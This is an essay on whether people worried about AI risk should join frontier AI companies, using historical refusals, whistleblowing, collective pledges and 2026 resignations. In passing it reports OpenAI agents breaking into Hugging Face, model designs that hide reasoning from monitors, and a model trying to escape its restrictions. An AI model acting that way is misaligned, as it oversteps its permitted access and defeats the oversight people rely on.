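The physicist Hans Bethe had more standing than almost anyone else who has tried to influence a weapons project from inside. He led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War. Early in 1950, he and eleven other physicists publicly urged the United States to promise never to use a hydrogen bomb first. After the Korean War broke out, he went back to Los Alamos to help develop the hydrogen bomb.

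Bethe later explained that somebody else would have worked on the bomb if he hadn't, and that he thought he might still be a force for disarmament at Los Alamos. He also hoped at first to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, which would have made both sides safer. That hope ended in the spring of 1951, after Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a design that could work. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Bethe later said his decision had seemed logical, but he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

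He did become a force for arms control. He advised President Eisenhower on whether the United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests, and his work helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. This is some evidence that a participant can keep his doubts and use his expertise to limit the weapon he helped build.

It doesn't show that Bethe had to build the hydrogen bomb. He was famous before he returned, and governments might have listened to him anyway. Rotblat, who left the wartime project, also spent decades working for disarmament, though mostly from outside government. Bethe's first hope also gave him little reason to join, because whether a hydrogen bomb was possible depended on physics, and another capable physicist would have reached the same answer. We would need to know what Eisenhower's advisers would have concluded without him to estimate his s, and how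 much sooner the bomb worked because of him to estimate the harm. Historians can make educated guesses about both, but Bethe couldn't have known either when he had to choose.

### Evidence that outsiders can use

Someone with access to a company's unreleased models can learn things that regulators and independent researchers can't. If she is allowed to share what she learns, she can make the project safer even when she hasn't persuaded her own managers. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how much this depends on permission.

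One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. METR published a detailed report in August. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI had encouraged its safety staff to draw on the expertise of independent organisations. They worry that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to do so.

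According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. Korbak says the company told him he had dealt with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

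OpenAI denies that it fired the three researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter describes. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni believes the researchers lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

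Outsiders can't settle this, because they don't know what information was shared. OpenAI's account is that the researchers broke its rules on sharing, while the researchers' account is that they were dismissed for conduct that had recently been normal. On either account, anyone who joins in order to inform outsiders should get written terms that say what she may share and with whom, and should accept that the company can change them.

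Companies are opening some official channels. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and that OpenAI ran a trial in which people from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside. These arrangements reduce the value of a private informant, since METR can now see much of what she would have passed on. But Anthropic's employees are not allowed to tell METR about the basic designs of its models, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

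The gap over designs may be important. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of deception. The three researchers had warned inside OpenAI that some new designs could make systems more capable but harder to understand or control. A design is also among a company's most valuable secrets, so the company will be reluctant to show outsiders the evidence they would need to judge that warning.

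### Warning the public

Some people plan to take a job, keep quiet and raise the alarm if they see something terrible. Rogero sympathises with the idea but gives three reasons to doubt it. Companies share their most sensitive information only with senior staff, and will restrict it further as the stakes rise. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company can move her away from sensitive work even if the law prevents it from firing her. And the danger may never become obvious to people outside.

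The second limit makes the third one worse, because if she can only do it once, she has a reason to wait for clearer evidence and may wait until it's too late. Rogero adds that some people already at the companies say privately that they would speak out, and that a newcomer is unlikely to get better access than they have. If he's right about them, her contribution to s is close to zero unless they end up staying silent. But she could still help if they do speak out, because a second witness can make a disputed warning much more believable.

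Confidentiality can make a warning vague. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about the risks of AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. An outsider couldn't tell whether they knew something alarming or just disagreed with the company's judgment.

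Warning together is safer than warning alone. By 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, which protected the signatories at both companies. Even so, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. The statement is too general to reveal secrets, so it uses the signatories' credibility but hardly any of their special knowledge.

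One signature out of 1,134 adds very little, but starting or shaping such a statement can add more. According to the letter from the three dismissed researchers, one of them, Jasmine Wang, coined the term "pacing" that the petition made popular, though someone else might have found another word that worked as well.

Individual warnings from current staff are still rare. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, recently published interviews about extinction risk with current and former employees of the companies, and most were former employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current employees and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. A candidate who values this route should therefore expect to be freer to speak after she leaves.

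### A good job in a harmful institution

A prison doctor can treat prisoners well in a prison that ought not to exist. Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI companies. He says people who join an institution should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. But their own work may do enough good to outweigh that harm. He knows people concerned about AI safety who work in institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall, and he thinks they are doing good there.

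The sum at the start supports his view. It includes only what changes because one person joins, not whether the company as a whole is good or bad. A safety researcher could lower the risk at a company that does enormous harm, and a company that does good overall may gain nothing from an extra engineer who speeds up its training.

Rogero's main objection is that the two can't be neatly separated, because most safety work at the companies either helps them build more powerful models or gives them an excuse to do so. A good doctor might likewise make it easier to keep the prison open. If a company releases a model earlier because of a researcher's safety work, the risk from the earlier release should be counted among the effects of her work. The objection is fair for some jobs, but it has to be checked for each one. A method that detects deception in a model may reassure hesitant managers, or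 it may give them a reason to stop, as similar tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Carlsmith applies the same scrutiny to his own job, helping to write the instructions that describe how Claude should behave. He raises the objection that better instructions won't help much because most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. He gives this some weight, but he thinks a system could also cause a disaster by obeying, as King Midas was ruined by getting exactly what he asked for. He also thinks the content of the instructions may affect how reliably a system follows them. Finally, he believes his background suits him unusually well to this task.

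### What the job does to the person

A participant who starts out worried may become less so, and pay is the most obvious pressure. Frontier AI companies give much of their pay in shares. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if she persuaded her company to accept a delay that cut its value by 10%. Carlsmith notes that anyone who invests in AI has a similar conflict of interest, but that a person with influence over a company's safety decisions can affect the value of her own shares much more directly. Senior people usually have the most influence and the most shares, so the second route depends on the people who could lose the most money.

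Colleagues can also change a recruit's views. Carlsmith expects to be much more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee or leader, and he recognises that a company can become an echo chamber. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, praises Anthropic's efforts to build a culture of safety, but has met people there who believe they will muddle through because they are more competent than their rivals. A recruit who hears this every day from clever, likeable people may come to believe it. She may also have good reason to change her mind, since her colleagues know things she didn't know when she joined. It's hard to tell from the inside whether she was persuaded by good reasons or by repetition. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos also found new reasons to stay after their original reason had gone.

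Some companies have restricted what people can say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this, OpenAI dropped the practice and told former staff that it would not enforce the agreements. Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind. Carlsmith calls them bad and says that Anthropic has discontinued them and no longer enforces the old ones.

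Joining can also change how safe the project looks to others. If a well-known critic of AI companies goes to work for one, people may conclude that the company is safer than they had thought. This can do harm even if her own work is excellent, because it may help the company recruit or make regulators more trusting. The sum has no separate letter for this effect, so it is simplest to subtract it from s, without counting it again in the refusal value, f.

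Carlsmith took precautions against each of these pressures before he started:

| Pressure | What he did or plans to do |
|---|---|
| Pay and shares | Keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave, or see the shares lose value |
| Colleagues' beliefs | Publish his main views before joining, and stay in touch with people who disagree |
| Limits on speech | Agree in advance that he needs approval only for writing about his work at Anthropic, and can otherwise write freely if he makes clear he speaks for himself |
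| Endorsement | Explain in public which of the company's views and actions he doesn't support |

He also says what would make him leave. If he can't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to go. If he concludes that the job was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and resign. But he thinks he is more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

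Carlsmith's precautions about money and speech are the most useful for others to copy, because a friend could check whether he had kept to them. His condition about having made a mistake is weaker, because he will decide for himself whether he has met it, after years in an environment he fears could change his judgment. A recruit could strengthen it by writing down, before she starts, a specific event that would meet it, such as the company releasing a model that has failed one of its own published safety tests, and asking someone outside the company to hold her to it.

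To estimate the danger roughly, suppose she removes 20 risk units a year as long as she stays willing to object, and each year there is a one in five chance that she stops. In her fourth year, after three of those chances, she can expect to remove only about ten. Someone who does routine safety work may lose less, since the work can remain useful whatever she believes. Someone who plans to say nothing until she is senior loses more, because she gives up the early years, when she is most likely to be willing to object.

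## When refusal changes something

A person who takes the job and gradually stops objecting loses her influence inside the company. She has also given up whatever she might have achieved by refusing, which is the last term in the sum. The refusal value is

f = p × V

Here p is the chance that her refusal changes what other people do (earlier it was the chance that the project goes ahead), and V is how much the risk falls if it does change what they do. The term a × h already includes the work the project loses by her absence. If colleagues follow her out, the loss of their work belongs in V.

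At the working figure of 7.5 risk units per worker, a research engineer with an added share of 0.7 and no quality gap adds 5.25 units by joining. If her refusal could delay the project by a month, and a year's delay is worth 10,000 units, V is about 830. Refusing then does as much good through its effect on other people as through her missing labour if it has a one in 160 chance of causing that delay. If the most she could hope for is a six-week hold on one training run, which Lifland estimates would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, V is about 70 and she needs a one in 13 chance. A graduate who ignores a recruiter's email doesn't have either chance of causing a delay.

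A person's refusal is more likely to change something if she has a skill the project can't replace in time, or if the law requires someone with her qualifications. Refusing just before a deadline, or when the public is already worried, also makes a change more likely. So does giving reasons that people believe, especially if she gives something up by refusing, and so does having colleagues who are close to refusing themselves. Rotblat had almost none of these advantages at Los Alamos, where security officers forbade him to explain why he was leaving.

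### When the careful people leave

V can also be negative. If a refusal persuades other worried people to leave, the project may end up with a less careful staff.

Suppose ten safety researchers at a careless company together remove 30 × √10, or about 95, units of risk, using the earlier formula in which each person adds less than the one before. One of them resigns in public. Without her, the team removes about five fewer units, a loss already included in s. Her resignation has a 10% chance of winning a change that removes 70 units, but a 30% chance of prompting four colleagues to leave. If they left, the remaining five would remove about 67 units, 23 fewer than the nine would have. So f is 0.1 × 70 − 0.3 × 23, or about zero.

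If the four who follow her are engineers working on training who each add 5.25 units of risk, their departure lowers the risk by 21 units and f rises to about 13. The same resignation can therefore be useless or valuable depending on who follows her. Unfortunately, people who work on safety are probably the most likely to follow someone who resigns over safety.

If safety staff leave, the company may also replace them with people who care less, as the Swiss experiments on immoral work would predict. But little is lost if the company was already ignoring its safety staff. A team that can't get computing power or see the riskiest projects removes little risk by staying, and its members might remove more by working elsewhere.

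### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, he wrote, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway performed badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. Losing customers didn't force the railway to improve, because it could rely on public money, and the customers who switched to lorries were the ones who would have complained the loudest.

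A frontier AI company with plenty of investors is in a similar position when a few worried employees leave. But Hirschman didn't conclude that people should always stay. He observed that the worse a harmful organisation gets, the more convinced a member becomes that he must stay to prevent something worse. He also described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War became recognised dissenters in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues could feel they had heard both sides, and could predict the doubters' objections and discount them.

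Quitting and complaining are not the only choices. An employee can refuse a single task, or threaten to leave unless something changes.

| Action | What the employer may lose | What she keeps | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting | Her work, and some of its reputation if she explains why | Freedom to speak, subject to any agreement she signed | She can do it only once, and if she says nothing it looks like an ordinary job change |
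| Refusing one task | Her work on that task | Her job and her access | A manager gives the task to someone else |
| Threatening to quit | Her work, unless it meets her demand | Her job, if the threat works | The employer doubts that she means it, or lets her go |
| Protesting in post | Goodwill among staff and the public | Her job, unless the employer dismisses her | Managers listen politely and carry on |

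Threatening to quit has an advantage over quitting, because the employer can still avoid the loss. The threat should therefore come with a demand the employer can meet, such as an outside review before a release. A demand to "be more responsible" is no use, because nobody can tell when the company has met it.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* recommends that anyone thinking of quitting get advice first, because they may be able to get what they want by threatening to leave. It also warns that someone who complains internally, gets nowhere and then leaks anonymously is easy to identify, because the company already knows who was unhappy. For someone who plans to act openly, it makes sense to protest first and quit last, because quitting rules out the other options.

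### Ten people and their thresholds

When one person refuses, sometimes a whole department follows and sometimes nobody does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that even very similar groups can differ this much. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose each of ten engineers will refuse a task once a certain number of the others have refused, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The engineer with a threshold of 0 refuses first. The engineer with a threshold of 1 then refuses, which makes two refusals and leads the engineer with a threshold of 2 to refuse. This continues until all ten have refused.

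If the second engineer's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the others stay the same, the first engineer still refuses, but no one else does, because nobody is willing to act after only one refusal. A manager would probably conclude that the first team was full of rebels and the second had only one, though nine of the ten people have the same thresholds in both teams.

So if nobody joins a refusal, that is weak evidence about how many people agreed with it or what the next refusal would do. Suppose an engineer from another team joins the lone refuser in the second group. The two engineers with thresholds of 2 then refuse too, making four, and the remaining seven follow one after another as their thresholds are met. If each of those nine followers would otherwise have added 5.25 units, the outsider's refusal removes about 47 units beyond her own labour. She can't know this in advance, but if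 she thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that all nine will follow her, f is about 2.4.

In the model, a refusal counts towards other people's thresholds only if they can see it, so quietly leaving and citing family reasons doesn't count. Thresholds also depend on how much a person would lose by refusing, so an employee with savings or another job offer will usually need fewer people to refuse first.

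### Promises that depend on other promises

People who would refuse together may not do so because none of them will go first. A conditional pledge can solve this. Each person promises to refuse if enough others promise too, and someone they all trust keeps the names secret until enough people have signed. Crowdfunding websites use a similar condition when they charge donors only if a project meets its target.

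In the second group of engineers, each person would write down how many others they need to refuse with them. The trusted person would see that if all ten refuse, each has nine companions, which is enough for everyone. The ten can then announce their refusal together. A pledge works even if every engineer needs all nine others, in which case none of them would have refused alone.

The required number of signatures has to be chosen with care. A pledge that needs all ten fails if a single person holds out, and the employer could offer that person a large raise to do so. If the pledge takes effect at six, the engineers with thresholds of 5 or less can go ahead without the rest. People may also sign and then lose their nerve, so a promise to do something specific on a given date is better than a general promise of support.

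Researchers at rival companies could jointly pledge to refuse. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which OpenAI tells its researchers to adopt a design that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic would build it first. The researchers could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first.

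This would remove the most common excuse for going ahead, but only between those two companies. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design, and that the arrangement might be on the edge of what American law allows. US law protects workers from dismissal when they act together over their own working conditions. A strike over the safety of the world in general wouldn't have the same protection, though the essay points out that automating research also threatens the researchers' own jobs.

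### The doctors who stopped an execution

California planned to execute Michael Morales just after midnight on 21 February 2006. A federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, worried that the sedative might fail and leave a prisoner paralysed but awake while the other drugs killed him. He gave the state a choice between using only a sedative and having an anaesthesiologist make sure Morales was unconscious. The state found two anaesthesiologists who agreed to attend.

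They withdrew within hours of the scheduled execution, after an appeals court indicated that they would have to step in if Morales woke or appeared to be in pain. They said this would be unethical. The state then decided to use the sedative alone, but Fogel required a licensed medical professional to inject it. Officials couldn't find one before the death warrant expired at midnight. California carried out no executions between then and 2019, when Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium.

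Two refusals had this effect because nearly every factor that raises p was present. A court had made the role compulsory, the warrant was about to expire, and medical associations already told doctors not to take part in executions, so any replacement was likely to refuse too.

In *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006), the surgeon Atul Gawande interviewed doctors who had taken part in executions, some of whom thought they were sparing prisoners pain. A Missouri judge required an anaesthesiologist for executions in 2006, but an appeals court overturned the requirement the following year and executions resumed in 2009. If doctors can block executions by refusing only because the law requires their participation, their refusal loses that effect once the requirement is removed.

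### Physicists against Star Wars

The Strategic Defense Initiative, which its critics called Star Wars, was President Reagan's programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept money from it. By mid-1986, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments.

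The programme continued anyway, and spent about $30 billion in its first decade. Its officials said they had more university applicants than they could fund. Most of the money went to defence contractors and government laboratories, whose staff had mostly not signed. The physicists were eminent, but the programme didn't need them in particular. Some signatories gave up very little, because their research would never have qualified for the money.

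The pledge may have done more as a public statement. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, and the signatures showed its members that many experts thought the plan wouldn't work. It's hard to separate the pledge's effect from that of other criticism. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, which had access to classified research, reported that it would take at least a decade to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles. So some of the most useful evidence against the programme came from people who were willing to study it from inside.

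### Google after Project Maven

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 eventually signed, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles ruling out AI for weapons.

The employees changed what Google did, but the work went ahead. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that the data company Palantir took over the contract and that the Pentagon has since used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. If V is only the reduction in risk from Maven itself, it was probably small, and it might have been negative if Palantir's staff objected less to what came next. If V also includes the effect of Google's principles, it was larger, because they restricted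 the company's other military work for almost seven years, until Google removed the relevant section in early 2025.

Google's managers have also become less willing to give in to employee protests. Lovely reports that the company fired 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. More than 600 at Google asked the company to refuse classified work. Google signed a deal that made its AI available to the Pentagon for classified work and "any lawful use".

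Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, protested inside the company before leaving. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he got more than 250 employees to back a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal. He resigned in July, after Google had signed the deal. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner objects that these commitments aren't binding. He seems to have won no change to the deal.

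Sofia Liguori had more success with a narrower demand. She left DeepMind over its military contracts and published its employment agreement, which forbade researchers to disparage the company for the rest of their lives. According to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, the company is now looking to amend the agreements, including those already in force. This would make it less risky for employees to speak out, though it wouldn't make any weapon safer. The demand was also easy to meet, because the clause was embarrassing and the company could drop it without losing customers.

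Some DeepMind staff want a formal right to refuse individual projects. They voted in the spring to unionise, and on 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to order a ballot whose result would bind Google. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while Steinhorn, writing in December, puts it at 1,200 and says the vote is near. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith from the start.

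The organisers want to be able to withdraw their work from technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on people. The company argues that a union may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts its members work on. If the union wins that argument, refusing a task would no longer mean risking one's job, and many people's thresholds for refusing should fall. But management could still give the task to an employee who doesn't mind, or to DeepMind's staff outside the UK. The right to refuse would do the most good on projects that only a few people know how to carry out.

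### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

The most effective threat by AI workers so far was meant to reinstate a chief executive, not to slow AI down. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had said it had jobs for all of them. Altman was back in charge within five days, and most of the board left.

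The employees had rare skills and made a specific demand, and nearly everyone could see that nearly everyone else had signed. They could also move to Microsoft, which made the threat believable and meant they risked little by making it. But Microsoft would have continued the same work with the same people, so their leaving might hardly have slowed AI development.

The employees had a financial interest in what they demanded. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and its collapse would have wiped out much of that money. If they had demanded a slowdown, they would have had to give up money. The episode shows that staff can overrule a board in less than a week, but not that 700 of them would do it for safety. Anyone who thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman should give this successful threat a negative V.

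### A resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He joined Anthropic in 2026, partly because of its reputation for caution, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. On 8 September that year, he announced that he was leaving the AI industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He accepted that his leaving wouldn't slow the AI race by itself, but hoped to add an insider's voice to the warnings.

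In the Turkish version of his post, published in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. He was hopeful that American companies could reach agreements, which he thought incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made easier.

The most unusual result of the researcher's resignation was that colleagues who had kept their jobs publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees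 of AI companies tend to be more worried than junior ones. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up that week.

This looks like a cascade in which people had long agreed and were waiting for someone to go first. One Anthropic employee wrote to the others that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some workers urged their executives to pause development. But people mostly spoke out rather than quit. They were evidently much more willing to post a warning than to give up a job.

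Other researchers had resigned earlier in the year with less effect. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes how Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, warned in February that the world was in peril but didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising. Coxon's reason was clearer than Sharma's and more alarming than Hitzig's. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he also gave up stock options by leaving two months before they would have vested. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity, presumably shares from his time at OpenAI.

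Timing probably mattered more than any of this. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September, the Hugging Face attack and an AI breakthrough in mathematics had made a warning more likely to spread. Coxon did not know how far his post would reach. If Lambert is right, p was low in February and high in September for reasons that had little to do with who resigned.

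Four days after the post, Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of the other leading companies supported him. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits both Coxon and the chief executives with the surge in public attention. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator.

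We can't tell how much of this would have happened without Coxon. Amodei had already signed a public statement about pacing in July, and OpenAI had paused some training in August. If the post raised the chance of Anthropic's later six-week delay by ten percentage points, that alone made f about 7 units, more than the 5.25 units that losing an ordinary engineer's labour removes. If someone else would have set off the same reaction two weeks later, f was much smaller. Any effect on legislation could outweigh both, because a law that delayed every company by a month would be worth around 830 units.

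Bilal Chughtai's departure from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety and alignment, became public on 14 September. Asianet Newsable quotes his view that AI "has the potential to kill us all". He called for companies to coordinate and end what he described as a manic race. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had endorsed Amodei's position the day before, so the resignation can't have caused that endorsement, but it may have added to the pressure on other companies.

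The two departures also remove different kinds of work. Coxon was making models more capable, so his leaving lowered a × h and drew attention to the danger. Chughtai was trying to make them safer. Unless DeepMind found an equally good replacement, or he does better work elsewhere, his leaving does more good than staying only if its effect on other people outweighs the loss of his safety work.

### What the July letter asked for

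The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but they didn't refuse anything themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for preparation for a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself. He thinks the restraint was deliberate, because it let people sign without believing it was time to slow down or agreeing on how great the danger is.

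This wording made it easier to gather signatures but also made the letter easier to satisfy. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports supportive replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but this didn't commit the company to anything. By September, more than 1,300 employees had signed, according to Nolan.

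John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter helps establish common knowledge, which means that people share a view, know that others share it, and know that the others know. In Granovetter's model, an engineer with a threshold of 50 who thinks she has five sympathisers will never act. After reading 1,300 signatures, she may still not act, but she will know that many others share her view. Hubinger and Marks probably took less of a risk in September because many colleagues had already signed in July.

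The tools have come mainly from the companies so far. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that by early December OpenAI had let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form, and had published a measure of how well its base models predict text. OpenAI suggested using the measure to track progress and help pace it. Amodei had set out what he thought legislation should contain. An agreed way to measure progress is useful, since nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of progress without one. But the letter asked for international tools with government support, and a metric that one company proposes for itself falls well short of that.

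A further letter could ask employees for a pledge, for example to stop work on training if staff at two rival companies made the same pledge and outside evaluators had found that a model was trying to escape its restrictions. Far fewer than 1,300 people would sign that, but fifty signatures from people who choose the experiments might still worry a company more, because it would lose their work on training if it ignored them.

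### If models can do the research

A company has less reason to give in to its researchers if its AI systems can do their work. Lovely argues that the power of people who work in AI is near its peak because their own work is making them unnecessary. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI could start to replace them as soon as next year. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union before the company can say that machines could replace them.

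All of these people want AI workers to organise, so they have a motive to make organising sound urgent. But a strike does lose force when the company can replace the strikers' work by running more copies of a model.

Workers' leverage may not decline smoothly as AI takes over their tasks, though. Suppose a training run involves 100 tasks and AI systems can do 90 of them. If the people who do the other ten refuse, the run can't finish. Those people can now stop the run as the whole staff once could, and fewer people have to be persuaded to refuse. They lose that power once AI systems can do the last ten tasks too, which could happen within a single generation of models.

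Most other employees will lose this leverage earlier. Those whose tasks the models have already taken over won't delay anything by leaving. The company can also choose who does the remaining work, and it may prefer people who have never signed a letter. That would make p very high for a handful of employees who are unlikely to refuse, and close to zero for the many who might.

Liguori is more optimistic about strikes. She told Steinhorn that the companies couldn't withstand a strike because systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance. That is a good argument for now, but it becomes weaker if the systems become able to maintain themselves, and maintenance seems easier to automate than choosing what to research.

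Automation should do less damage to refusals that work through public opinion. People listened to Coxon because he had seen the work from inside, and they would have listened even if a model could have taken over his job the next day. But insiders are only worth listening to if they know what is going on, and few will know if a small inner team does the most important research.

An employee who thinks she might refuse one day therefore has a reason to prepare early. She can find out which colleagues would join her, agree with them on the event that would make them refuse, and sign a conditional pledge while the company still needs them. None of this commits her to refusing if the event never happens. She may get little warning, because the managers who decide when to hand her work to a model have no reason to tell her in advance.

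## When many people reason the same way

People with the same worries and the same information often make the same choice, even without coordinating. These correlated decisions are a problem for anyone who considers only the effect of her own choice, because 40 people making the same choice may change a great deal even if one person making it would change nothing.

Suppose a project needs 80 specialists, only 100 exist, and 40 of them have misgivings. If one of the 40 refuses, the project can still fill every post, and the same is true if 20 refuse. The 21st refusal is the first to matter, because it leaves 79 people for 80 posts. If all 40 refuse, the project is 20 people short.

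Suppose also that the project needs at least 80 specialists to run, and that running it adds 2,000 risk units. If all 40 apply, each can truthfully say that the project would have run without her. Her added share, r, is zero, because someone is waiting to take her place. Yet the project couldn't have run without the 40 as a group. If all 40 refuse, the project fails, but it would also have failed if one of them had joined, because it would have had only 61 specialists. So each refuser can truthfully say that her refusal made no difference either.

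### Harm that people do only together

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two people who shoot him at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person makes him worse off than he would have been anyway. Someone who looks only at the effects of each act has to conclude that neither person acts wrongly. Parfit considers this absurd, and he includes the reasoning behind it in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

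Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Otherwise the group could include people who played no part in it. In his example, Parfit would have lived if his two killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death.

This works for two killers but not for 100 willing specialists. Any 21 of them could have stopped the project by refusing, so there are a vast number of smallest groups, and no specialist belongs in one more than another. Parfit knew of this difficulty and gave an example in which five people stand on a platform to raise a lift full of trapped miners when four would have been enough. He concludes that a person has no moral reason to join a group that is doing good if she believes it is already large enough. By that rule, a specialist who knows that 21 others have refused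 need not join them. Parfit also says that people should do their part in a joint effort if they believe enough others will. But this offers no guidance to a specialist who expects only five others to refuse, so it gives no one a reason to go first.

Other philosophers objected to the appeal to groups. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* reports that Frank Jackson denied that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, need to avoid this supposed mistake. Eggleston agreed with Parfit that it is a mistake, but thought Parfit's argument gave moral weight to merely taking part, which conflicted with Parfit's other views. The article argues that we can condemn acts that together harm people without giving weight to mere participation.

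### Parfit changes his mind

In his unpublished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit says he has come to believe that the mistake was his own, and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He distinguishes the act that would turn out best from the act that is best on the evidence. Suppose ten miners are together in one of two flooding shafts, with each shaft equally likely. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third gate, although we could save all ten if we knew where they were.

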